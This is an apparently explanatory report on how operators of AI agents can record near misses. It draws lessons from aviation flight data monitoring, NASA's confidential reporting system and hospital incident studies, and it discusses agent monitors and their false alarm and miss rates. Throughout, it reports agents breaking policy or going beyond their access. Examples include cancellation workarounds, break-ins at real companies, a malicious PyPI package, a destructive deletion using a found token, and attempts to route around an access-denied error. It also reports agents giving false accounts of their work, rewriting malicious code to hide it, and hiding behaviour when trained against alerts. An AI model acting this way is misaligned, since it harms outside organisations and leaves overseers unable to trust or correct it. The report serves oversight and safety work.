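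Only some blocked actions need investigating. The operator can just count blocked deletions of scratch files, but needs a full record of a blocked deletion of a live database, or of any dangerous action that reached the last barrier. The most useful part of the investigation is often finding out whether there was another barrier behind the one that worked. The operator must keep the rejected tool calls to do this, and the US agencies' practices also include preserving them.

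### A skipped check with the right result

Suppose an airline's agent must confirm that a ticket is refundable before it cancels a booking. It cancels without checking, and the ticket turns out to be refundable. The customer is satisfied and the database is correct, but the agent would have issued a wrongful refund if the customer had held a non-refundable ticket.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases latent failures and proposes a way to find them. The method builds on ToolGuard, a framework that turns a written policy into executable checks, or guards. It examines an agent's trajectory to test whether the agent had enough information to justify each decision to call a tool. The researchers applied it to several models acting as agents on τ²-verified Airlines, a set of airline customer-service tasks in which agents use tools to read and change records.

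The usual way of scoring such tasks is to compare the final state of the database with the correct one. Rabinovich and colleagues found latent failures in 8–17% of the trajectories in which the agent made a call that changes data, even though the final state was correct. At those rates, an operator with a thousand such trajectories a day would miss 80 to 170 latent failures by comparing only final states.

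*Soteria* (2026) includes an example from a related benchmark, τ²-bench. A user asked an agent running GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent read both reservations and the user's details, then read the reservations again. It upgraded one to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy did not allow. It then cancelled that reservation without checking whether the user had already flown part of the trip. The benchmark gave it full credit because cancellation was the expected result.

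Other results suggest that neither error messages nor the calls themselves would reveal most such problems.

- Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied failures by an inexpensive agent on τ²-bench's airline tasks. In 78% of them, the agent left the data in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error.
- *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the benchmark's airline policy into 43 requirements. Of these, 29 concern the process leading up to a call, so a program that inspects only the call's contents cannot verify them.

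A skipped check is more dangerous when a system's tools do not block forbidden changes. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that, among calls that successfully changed data in tasks with a correct outcome, a plain agent had skipped at least one required lookup in 25.4% of the airline calls and 47.6% of the retail calls. These rates are not comparable with those of Rabinovich and colleagues, who count trajectories rather than individual calls. Reddy and colleagues found that the tools in the airline tasks would carry out forbidden changes, but they describe a retail setting in which the tools refuse calls that break the rules. If the tools in *PolicyGuide*'s retail tasks worked the same way, many of the skipped lookups there had a planned barrier behind them.

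An operator should therefore count how often its agents skip each required check, and first investigate the skips where the tool would have accepted a wrong call. Some flagged calls will be harmless. The guards are translated automatically from the policy, and a translation error could make a sound decision look uninformed.

### A breach that the agent took for a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation, but according to TechRadar, the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner.

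It is unclear whether the agencies' definition covers this case, since a model that attacks what its operator has described as a practice target is arguably following instructions. Under a definition based on effects, the model's belief makes no difference, because the systems it entered belonged to someone else. The effects-based definition is better for deciding what to record. Whatever the model believed, the affected organisation needs to know about the intrusion, and the operator has to find out why its test network was open.

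What the agent believed still affects which fix will work. If an agent attacked a real company because its instructions described the network falsely, the operator can correct the instructions and close the network. If it recognised that the company was real and carried on, closing the network would not change that behaviour. The evidence may not show which happened. SC Media reports that in the AISI runs, the Mythos 5 agent's reasoning referred to the real world at some points and to a test environment at others, and AISI could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real people. The record should quote the relevant reasoning and leave the field for belief open if the passages conflict.

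### An agent that corrects itself

An agent may delete the wrong records, notice the mistake and restore them from a backup. Comparing the database before and after would show no change, even though the records were missing for some minutes and were restored only because the agent noticed. This is a near miss unless the operator has measured how reliably its agents notice such mistakes, because without that measurement the operator cannot count self-correction as a planned barrier.

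If an agent considers a deletion in its reasoning but decides against it, there is much less to record because it took no action. Recording every rejected idea would flood the operator with reports about agents that were behaving well.

An agent can also make a correction to cover up what it did. After Demir's warning, the agent in the AISI test rewrote its malicious code to look harmless and claimed that the earlier version was left over from private testing. Someone who saw only the final version might have credited the agent with fixing an error. For each self-correction, staff should record whether the agent acted before anyone challenged it and whether it reported the mistake accurately. They should take both facts from the trajectory, since Kaya and colleagues found that agents sometimes miss or deny the damage in their own reports.

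### Heinrich's ratio

Safety managers have long justified recording minor events by citing a ratio that H. W. Heinrich, of the Travelers insurance company, proposed in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). For every accident that caused a major injury, he wrote, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Managers came to draw the ratio as a triangle, and many inferred that reducing the events at the base would reduce those at the top in proportion.

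Fred Manuele, in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), objected that nobody could check Heinrich's figures because his original records were not available. He also argued that many severe injuries have causes that minor ones do not share. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005, an independent panel chaired by James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates at its US refineries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Measures that prevent slips and cuts do not necessarily make pressure vessels safer.

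In *Exploring the relationship between major hazard, fatal and non-fatal accidents through outcomes and causes* (2015), Linda Bellamy analysed more than 20,000 Dutch workplace accidents. She concluded that smaller accidents can reveal the causes of larger ones, as long as both involve the same type of hazard.

For agents, this means grouping events by their route to harm, which covers the kind of action, what it could damage and which barriers stand in the way. An agent's unrequested search for access tokens belongs in the same group as the PocketOS deletion, which began with such a search, while a malformed reply to a customer belongs in a different one. An operator that counted both groups together could halve its total by fixing the malformed replies without reducing the risk of a deletion.

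An operator can't wait for many small events before taking a type of harm seriously. AISI had never before seen an agent use social engineering, meaning deception to get people to do what it wanted, against real people. Operators should record even a single event if it had the potential for harm.

### A rule for the operator

These cases lead to a rule that an operator could adopt before its agents start work:

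1. Open a full record for any action that caused harm or broke a boundary, written or implied. Do this whatever the agent believed and whether or not an attacker was involved.
2. Open a full record for any event that could have caused serious harm if luck, an outsider, the agent's own correction or the operator's last barrier stopped it.
3. Count the other actions that planned barriers stopped, grouped by route to harm, and have someone read a random sample.
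4. Count skipped checks by the check concerned. Open a full record for the first of each kind, and for any that came before a serious action that nobody could have undone.

The operator has to decide beforehand what "serious" means for its own systems, for example the loss of any customer data that has no separate backup. It can test the rule on a past month of logs. If the rule produces more full records than staff can investigate, the operator can narrow the fourth item to the checks that protect money or personal data. A stricter definition of "serious" would also reduce the number, but it would exclude the events staff could learn the most from.

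## Capturing events from agent logs

Most agent runs finish without anyone reading their logs, so an operator that relies on staff to notice near misses will overlook many of them. Software can search every log instead. Airlines have used this method for more than twenty years.

### Flight data monitoring

Flight operational quality assurance (FOQA) is the routine collection and analysis of data from ordinary flights, including those on which nobody noticed a problem. Outside the United States it usually goes by the name of flight data monitoring or flight data analysis. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes the process:

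1. Sensors measure the aircraft's speed, height, roll angle and other parameters, most of them once a second. Some recorders store more than 2,000 parameters.
2. Every few days, mechanics collect the stored data, or a wireless link sends it to the airline's safety office.
3. Software compares the data with limits that the airline has chosen, such as a descent of 1,000 feet per minute on approach. It flags each case beyond a limit, called an exceedance.
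4. A team that includes experienced pilots checks whether each flagged event is genuine and decides what to do about it.

The pilot doesn't have to report anything, or even to have noticed.

An airline can set several limits for one parameter. In the FAA's example, the software counts every bank steeper than 45 degrees so that analysts can follow the trend. At 60 degrees, the team may also contact the crew or investigate the flight. The check in step 4 matters because a flight can cross a limit for a good reason. For example, an aircraft far from the radio beam marking the centre of a runway may be moving across to land on a parallel one.

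Exceedances leave out the flights that stayed within limits, so airlines also study all flights together. An analyst might plot each flight's highest speed on final approach and see the whole distribution rise gradually before any flight crosses a limit. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority calls such trends precursors and encourages airlines to monitor them (*Flight Data Analysis Programmes (FDAP) for air transport operations*, 2025). If an aircraft scrapes its tail on landing, the airline can also use this data to check whether its other crews land in nearly the same way, which would point to training as the cause.

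According to the FAA, combined data from many flights has proved more useful than a detailed record of any single flight for finding the causes of systemic problems. If every type of aircraft descends too fast at one airport, the likely cause is the approach to that airport. If only one type does, the analyst can look at that type.

The programme includes protections for pilots, who might resist being watched this closely. The software removes details that identify the crew, and only a "gatekeeper", usually a captain chosen by the pilots' association, can link an event to a person. According to the US Department of Transportation, the FAA will not use data from an approved programme to take enforcement action against an airline or its employees, except over criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA confirmed in 2026 that the programme remains voluntary in the United States, while Australia requires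 it for operators of certain aircraft.

### From flight parameters to tool calls

Fixed limits work for some agent events. A program can count the deletions in a run, or flag any use of an access token that the operator did not issue for the task. The limits can also have levels. For example, the operator might count every run with more than 50 deletions and investigate any run that deletes something from a live system.

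According to CASA, most of the triggers that airlines use are composites, which combine a measurement with the phase of flight or the state of the aircraft. Agents need composites even more, because a command such as deleting a storage volume may be routine in a test environment. The trigger therefore has to combine the command with the environment the agent was supposed to stay in. For PocketOS, a suitable trigger would have been the use of a token from a file unrelated to the task, provided the harness logged where each token came from.

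An operator can also borrow the statistical method, for example by plotting refused tool calls per run and comparing the weeks before and after a model update. If the average doubles, something has changed, even if no single run looks alarming.

Fixed rules work less well for agents than for aircraft. A 60-degree bank is unusual on any airline flight, but whether a shell command is appropriate depends on what the user asked for. Rules take little compute, and engineers can see exactly why one fired, but no list of rules will cover every way an agent can exceed its instructions. To catch what the rules miss, operators use monitors that judge whether the agent's actions fitted its task.

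Either kind of search takes time to tune. The FAA describes airlines starting with a single fleet, usually 15 to 25 equipped aircraft, and needing three to six months between the first recordings and the official start of the programme. It warns that checking the data usually takes much longer than expected. An operator could likewise start with one agent in one environment, though nobody has shown how long the tuning takes for agents.

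CASA also warns that crews may start flying to stay within the monitored numbers instead of following standard procedures, which would make flying less safe. A developer could create a similar problem by training an agent to avoid alerts. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour. An operator that wants its logs to stay informative should therefore be wary of using alerts as a training signal.

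### What each record should contain

Ezell and colleagues derive their list of fields from the possible causes of an incident, which they divide into system factors (such as training and scaffolding), contextual factors and cognitive errors. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent finds. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does. The researchers use this category without assuming that the agent has a human-like mind. For each group, they ask what an investigator would need to see to confirm or rule out a cause.

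The table below adapts their list to near misses. The last two rows draw on the second source, a registry of public incidents.

| Field | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Task, instructions and permissions | Whether the agent went beyond its task, and what else it could have reached |
| Versions of the model and scaffold, with their settings | Which other runs may share the flaw, and whether a recent update introduced it |
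| Web pages, files and tool results that the agent read | Whether hidden instructions or missing information contributed |
| Reasoning | What the agent assumed about its situation |
| Tool calls, including failed and rejected ones | What the agent did and what it tried to do |
| How the agent gained access to each tool | Whether it used a credential it was given or one it found |
| State of the affected system before and after | What actually changed |
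| What stopped the event | Whether a planned barrier worked, and whether another stood behind it |
| How the event came to light | Which events the monitor misses and people catch |

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows why an operator needs more than a description of the event. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's requests or had recognized the difference and complied anyway. These two failures call for different fixes, and an operator would need the assistant's reasoning and the filters' outputs to tell which one occurred.

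*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows how much information is lost when records are assembled afterwards from public accounts. Its registry has 487 records of agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. For 390 of them (80%), the sources do not establish what the safeguard did, and the level of tool access is unknown for all 487. The researchers therefore decline to draw any conclusion about which safeguards work. Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose, but this gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate the gaps in their own data.

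Near misses are especially scarce in the registry. Of its 92 failures without an attacker, 87 had real consequences for someone and only five did no harm. Agents have surely had more than five harmless failures since 2022. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report cases where controls worked, so an operator who wants to study near misses will have to find them in its own logs.

Two of the registry's conventions are worth copying. When a source does not mention a safeguard, the researchers enter "unknown" rather than "none", so that later readers do not take missing information as evidence that there was no safeguard. They also classify an agent's autonomy by what it did in the event, not by what its maker advertised. The Replit coding agent that deleted SaaStr's database counts as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task a user had delegated but issued several consequential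 commands without approval for each.

Full logs contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the incident report and keeping the full one for investigators who ask for it.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The monitor, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns any suspect behaviour a category and a severity level and alerts the teams that investigate. People see only the interactions that look problematic, which limits how much of their colleagues' work they read.

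Over five months, the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden plan of its own.

In one alert, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that the wording of its own standing instructions had encouraged this, and changed the wording. Similar events became less frequent but did not stop. The event did no harm, but the faulty instructions could have affected any session that used them.

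Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups. Out of tens of millions of trajectories, that could still be tens of thousands. Custom set-ups may differ from standard ones in ways that affect risk, so the operator can't assume that the missing runs resemble the rest. The coverage figure also applies only to internal coding work and doesn't measure coverage of other uses of agents, such as testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

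A delay of 30 minutes is short compared with the days an airline may wait for flight data, but the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. At that speed, a monitor that reads finished sessions can record the event but not prevent it. OpenAI said a shorter delay might eventually let it check actions before the agent takes them.

OpenAI also found that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, and others that people would probably have missed. This is useful evidence because the reports came from a separate source, but its strength depends on how many reports there were. If employees had reported 30 interactions and the monitor had caught all 30, its true miss rate for events of that kind could still plausibly be as high as 10%. Employees also tend to report events that are easy to notice, which may also be easy for a monitor to detect, so both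 could miss the same subtle events.

OpenAI acknowledged that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor caught every attempt in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several respects. The absence of top-severity alerts is therefore much stronger evidence against obvious scheming than against anything harder to detect.

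### False alarms when near misses are rare

Even an accurate monitor can overwhelm its users with false alarms if the events it looks for are rare. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose an operator has 10 million runs, of which 100 contain a near miss. The monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary runs, or about 10,000. The operator therefore receives about 10,090 alerts, of which fewer than one in a hundred is genuine.

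In general, if *b* is the share of runs that contain a near miss, *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the rate of false alarms, then

share of alerts that are genuine = *s* × *b* ÷ (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is much smaller than *f*, as it is here, most alerts are false alarms, whatever the sensitivity. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would find nine more near misses but barely change the number of alerts. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would remove about 9,000 alerts.

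Adding a second stage that examines only the runs flagged by the first can reduce false alerts. The second stage can spend more time and compute on each run because it has far fewer to read. For example, it might discard 99% of the false alerts while keeping 90% of the genuine ones.

| Illustrative example | Genuine | False | Total | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 | about 10,090 | 0.9% |
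| After the second stage | 81 | about 100 | about 181 | 45% |

If a person needs ten minutes to review an alert, the first list would take about 1,700 hours and the second about 30. The second list omits 19 near misses, nine more than the first.

The second stage is useful only if it can identify the first stage's mistakes. If both use the same model with similar instructions, and the first wrongly flags a legitimate clean-up job, the second may well do the same. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,000 would remain, and only one alert in 26 would be genuine. It helps to give the second stage information that the first lacked, such as the user's permissions or the state of the database after the run.

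Finding out what the monitor missed is harder. In the example, the first stage leaves ten near misses among nearly 10 million unflagged runs, so a reviewer reading them at random would need to read about a million to expect to find one. A random sample can reveal common problems that the monitor misses, but it can't measure the miss rate for rare ones. The operator can instead plant known near misses in the logs and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its sensitivity is about 90% for events like those. As with OpenAI's sabotage test, the planted events may be easier to catch than real ones, so the operator should treat the result as optimistic.

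A small operator may not need a second stage. With 10,000 runs a month, the same first stage would raise about ten false alarms, which one person could read in an afternoon.

### What Anthropic found in old runs

Anthropic found the break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 when it searched its old test records, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. The break-ins affected three organisations and had gone unnoticed for up to about three months.

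| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the break-ins takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its disclosure |
| 23 July | Anthropic halts its cybersecurity tests and begins to review past runs |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies the break-ins |
| 27 July | Anthropic informs the affected organisations it can reach, and Irregular, the company that ran the tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

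The dates come mainly from Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* and Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*, two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third at the time of the disclosure.

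The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have gained internet access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the exercises, in which Claude had to find secret data hidden on a fictional company's network. In the most serious case, the fictional company's name happened to match a real internet domain. After failing to get into the simulated target, Opus 4.7 found the real company in four runs and entered its systems, where it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

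In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python code. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic learned what its model had done only from the July review. The third break-in involved an internal research model, which scanned roughly 9,000 targets, according to Alspach.

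Anthropic took about a day to find events it had overlooked for months. The evidence was in its records, but nobody had searched for it because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were connected to the internet. The instructions described the tests as offline, so any successful connection to an outside address contradicted their design. A fixed rule that flagged such connections would probably have caught the first break-in in April, provided the harness logged the connections.

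Operators should write some of their rules for events they believe cannot happen. These rules should never fire, so they add little review work, and any alert means that the operator was wrong about its own system. Leaving them out would be a mistake comparable to NASA's failure to test the shuttle's tiles against large pieces of foam.

Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that the three break-ins involved six runs. That is about one run in 23,500. At this rate, the first-stage monitor in the illustrative example would have raised five or six genuine alerts and about 141 false ones, which a small team could read in a few days. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, because these were hacking exercises on models without the safeguards Anthropic applies to its public versions. It is also a minimum, because reviewers may have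 missed some events.

Retention periods limit how far back an operator can search its logs for events. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day limit, an operator that began searching in late July would have found nothing from April. The longer period would not have helped find undetected events, because it applied only to violations Anthropic had already detected.

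Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, and longer if an investigation requires it. They would also keep logs longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's account. Shorter periods reduce storage costs and better protect privacy. Airlines face a similar trade-off, and according to CASA they archive the full flight data after analysing it but keep the exceedances readily available for much longer. An operator could likewise delete the text of old conversations but keep a short list of tool calls, tokens used and addresses contacted. That list would have revealed a connection to the internet, but not what the agent thought it was doing.

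Each time an operator discovers an event, it can search its old logs for similar ones. After finding the four Opus 4.7 runs, for example, an operator could look for all other exercises in which a fictional company shares its name with a real one.

### Agents' reports on themselves

Asking the agent what happened is quicker than reading a long trajectory. Its answer can be useful, but the operator should check each statement in it. Agents gave false accounts of their actions in both the experiments by Kaya and colleagues and the AISI runs.

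An agent's report can be wrong even when the agent has concealed nothing. Help Net Security reports that in two of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model concluded that the real company had been included in the exercise on purpose. If asked for a summary, the model could have reported, consistent with that conclusion, that it had attacked a permitted target. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said that in most cases its models held a false belief about whether the environment was real. The instructions had helped create that belief, so agents asked whether they had stayed within the test would have repeated Anthropic's own mistake.

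The reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is better evidence than an account it gives afterwards, because nobody has yet asked it to explain itself. This reasoning can also reveal assumptions that the tool calls alone would not. Anthropic reported only one case in which a model continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably real, and said that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a live system. Both findings must rest largely on what the models wrote. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

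Airlines combine several kinds of evidence for the same reason. After a heavy landing, in an example from CASA, the crew's report provides the context, the flight data provides the measurements and the engineers' report describes the result. An operator can divide the work in a similar way:

- The agent's account and reasoning suggest why it acted.
- The tool calls establish what it did.
- The state of the affected system establishes what changed.

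After the PocketOS deletion, the agent said it had assumed that only the test environment would be affected. The tool calls can confirm which token it used and which volume it deleted, and the missing data confirms the effect, but neither can confirm what the agent assumed. An investigator could check the trajectory for any attempt to find out which environment the volume belonged to. They could also rebuild the situation in a sandbox, with the same version of the model and scaffold, and run it many times, clearly labelling the volume as live in half of the runs. If the agent rarely deleted the labelled volume but often deleted the unlabelled one, its explanation would gain support. If it deleted both equally often, the operator should look for another cause. This test is possible only if the record includes the versions and settings.

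Self-reports are still worth collecting as an extra source of alerts. If an agent reports that it may have deleted the wrong records, the operator should open a record at once, because checking the claim takes little effort compared with the harm that ignoring it could cause. Staff should never close a record because an agent reports that all went well. They should keep the agent's account in its own field, note which statements the logs confirm or contradict, and count the contradictions for each version of the model. If a new version's reports contradict the logs more often than the old version's did, staff should check them more closely and investigate the change as an anomaly.

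## Getting people to report

An operator with a good monitor can still learn from reports, because staff, users and outsiders know things about an agent's work that never enter a log. OpenAI's monitor had flagged every interaction that its employees reported, but that comparison covered only events inside logged sessions.

### What a log leaves out

A log can show that an agent deleted forty files, but perhaps only the user knows that three of them mattered. Engineers may have given the agent an administrator's token because the restricted one kept failing. Those sessions would look unusually smooth in the log because no tool calls were denied.

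The effects of an agent's actions are often visible only to outsiders. According to a count by Mitiga's co-founder in TechRadar, about half of the unauthorised actions by AI developers' agents reached an outside party. He cites a false tip that went undetected for 72 days after one of Anthropic's models sent it to Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. One was an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

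Reports also help staff decide which logs to read. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A complaint that gives a date and an address is a much better starting point than the full set of incidents.

Several reports of the same event can be more useful than one. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's database. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

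### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

Six weeks before the 1974 TWA crash, there was a near miss on the same approach. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 so that such warnings would reach every airline. However, pilots who reported mistakes to the FAA would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its enforcement role would discourage reporting, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, and asked NASA to run the system instead. NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power to punish pilots, began taking reports on 15 April 1976 with funding from the FAA.

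The process below follows the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

1. Someone describes an event or hazard on a form. There are versions for pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators, but anyone may file.
2. NASA screens the report. It sends information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and information about accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA. These reports keep their names.
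3. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads the report. If something is unclear, NASA staff can contact the reporter, whose details are on an identity strip attached to the form.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved.
5. If the report points to a hazard that someone should fix, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. The alert does not order it to do anything.
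6. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and discusses some of them in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

Analysts have to ask their questions before they return the strip, because afterwards NASA no longer knows who filed the report. NASA also can't tell a pilot a year later that the airport has moved a confusing sign, so reporters have to learn about results from the newsletter and other publications.

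The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence in an enforcement action, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA can still act if it learns of the violation in another way, for example from radar data. In that case, it may record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

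- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip provides that proof, so a pilot who accidentally drifts below an assigned altitude has a personal reason to report it promptly, even if nobody else seems to have noticed.

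NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It received 8,846 in February 2026, about 69% of them from pilots and only 3% from mechanics. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew the programme's paperwork approval, estimates 126,000 aviation reports a year, each taking about half an hour to complete. Airlines forward 85% of them electronically from their own reporting systems, so employees don't have to describe an event twice. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report.

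Nobody knows how many near misses occur, so these volumes do not show what share people report. Changes in volume are also hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which runs a separate reporting programme, received 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. Safety may have improved, but ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) acknowledges that participation may have fallen instead.

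### What hospitals miss

In *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000), Paul Barach and Stephen Small compared reporting systems in aviation, nuclear power and other industries outside medicine, and argued that medicine should copy them. They said near misses are more common than harmful events and easier for staff to discuss because nobody was hurt. People can also study how someone recovered from the mistake, they argued. They recommended features including protection from punishment, confidentiality, independent analysis, an easy form, quick feedback and lasting support from leaders.

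England and the US Veterans Health Administration adopted much of this. In 2003, England set up the National Reporting and Learning System, which gathered reports from local hospital systems. Most reported events caused no harm. England has since replaced the system with Learn from Patient Safety Events. The Veterans Health Administration founded a National Center for Patient Safety in 1999 and had its hospitals rank close calls by the harm they could have done. It also arranged for NASA to run a confidential outside system modelled on the one for aviation. Its protections did not cover crimes or deliberately unsafe acts.

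Hospital studies can measure under-reporting because reviewers can look for harm in patients' records and check whether anyone reported it. *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Ali Sari et al., 2007) did this for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. Of the 324 incidents found across both sources, reviewers found 303 in the records and staff had reported 54. Staff reports included 21 incidents that the reviewers had missed, so record review could not replace reporting. But staff reports identified only 6 of the 110 admissions in which the reviewers found harm to patients.

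The US health department's inspector general used a similar design on a larger scale. The office had identified 299 harm events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. In 2023, it surveyed the hospitals about these events, and 154 hospitals answered for 266 of them. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that hospitals had not captured 49% of them in any incident reporting or surveillance system. It was unclear whether they had captured another 16%, so the share missed could be as high as 65%.

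An earlier study by the same office, published in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86%, according to TechTarget. Some of the fall to 49% may come from a broader measure, and staff may not have become much more willing to report. The title of the 2012 study refers to incident reporting systems, while the 2025 study also counted other kinds of surveillance. In the later study, hospitals most often detected events by manually reviewing medical records, according to OR Manager (2025).

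Many staff did not think of the missed events as harm, or said that capturing them was not standard practice. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes this largely to hospitals' narrow definitions of harm. Other explanations reported in *OR Manager* include harm that was indistinguishable from the patient's existing illness (20% of responses), the lack of a reporting protocol (16%), and a belief that the hospital's systems should have flagged the event (8%).

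### Which features raised reporting

No study cited here tested the features one at a time. Aviation introduced confidentiality, protection from penalties and an independent agency together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its success. NASA predicts a significant loss of reports if the protections disappear. That is plausible, given why the FAA brought NASA in, but it is a forecast, and it comes from the agency that runs the system.

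The evidence that convenience matters is more direct. Most aviation reports now reach NASA through a form the employee has already completed for the airline. These employees might have reported to NASA even if it required a second form, but the extra work would have given them a reason not to.

Staff also need to know that an event is reportable. Hospitals lost reports because staff first had to decide whether an event counted as harm, and many decided it didn't. NASA advises aviators, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", which leaves analysts to classify the events.

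People may not report incidents even when they know that a reporting system exists. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses at six Australian hospitals in *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (2006). Nearly all knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but more than half of each group named lack of feedback as a barrier. More than half of the doctors also said that the form took too long or that the incident seemed too trivial.

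Legal duties did not ensure reporting either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but the hospitals reported only five. The sample is small, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

Wei and Heim explain that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who made a mistake have a reason not to report it if the report can lead to a fine. They suggest separate systems, as in aviation, where the FAA still enforces its rules but doesn't use the reports to do so.

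### Who reports to an agent's operator

In 2023, Shrishak proposed that AI developers and deployers adopt aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach to reporting. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA include inbound reporting channels among an operator's preparations, according to National Law Review. The design in the table is adapted for agents, and nobody has yet published a test of it.

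| Reporter | What they may know | How they could report |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and other staff | Shared tokens, disabled checks, alerts that everyone ignores | A short form that attaches the trajectory, sent to a team outside the project |
| Users | What they wanted, and whether the result was right | A button in the session that saves the log and asks what went wrong |
| Outsiders | Unexpected messages, code, accounts or traffic | A public address that needs no account, listed on any profile the agent uses |

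In September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can report a case, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and the safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. The framework is broad enough to include near misses, but users and outsiders would need their own channels.

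The team that receives reports should not work under the manager whose project would suffer if the agent stopped. A large operator could use its audit or safety staff, while a small one might hire an outside firm.

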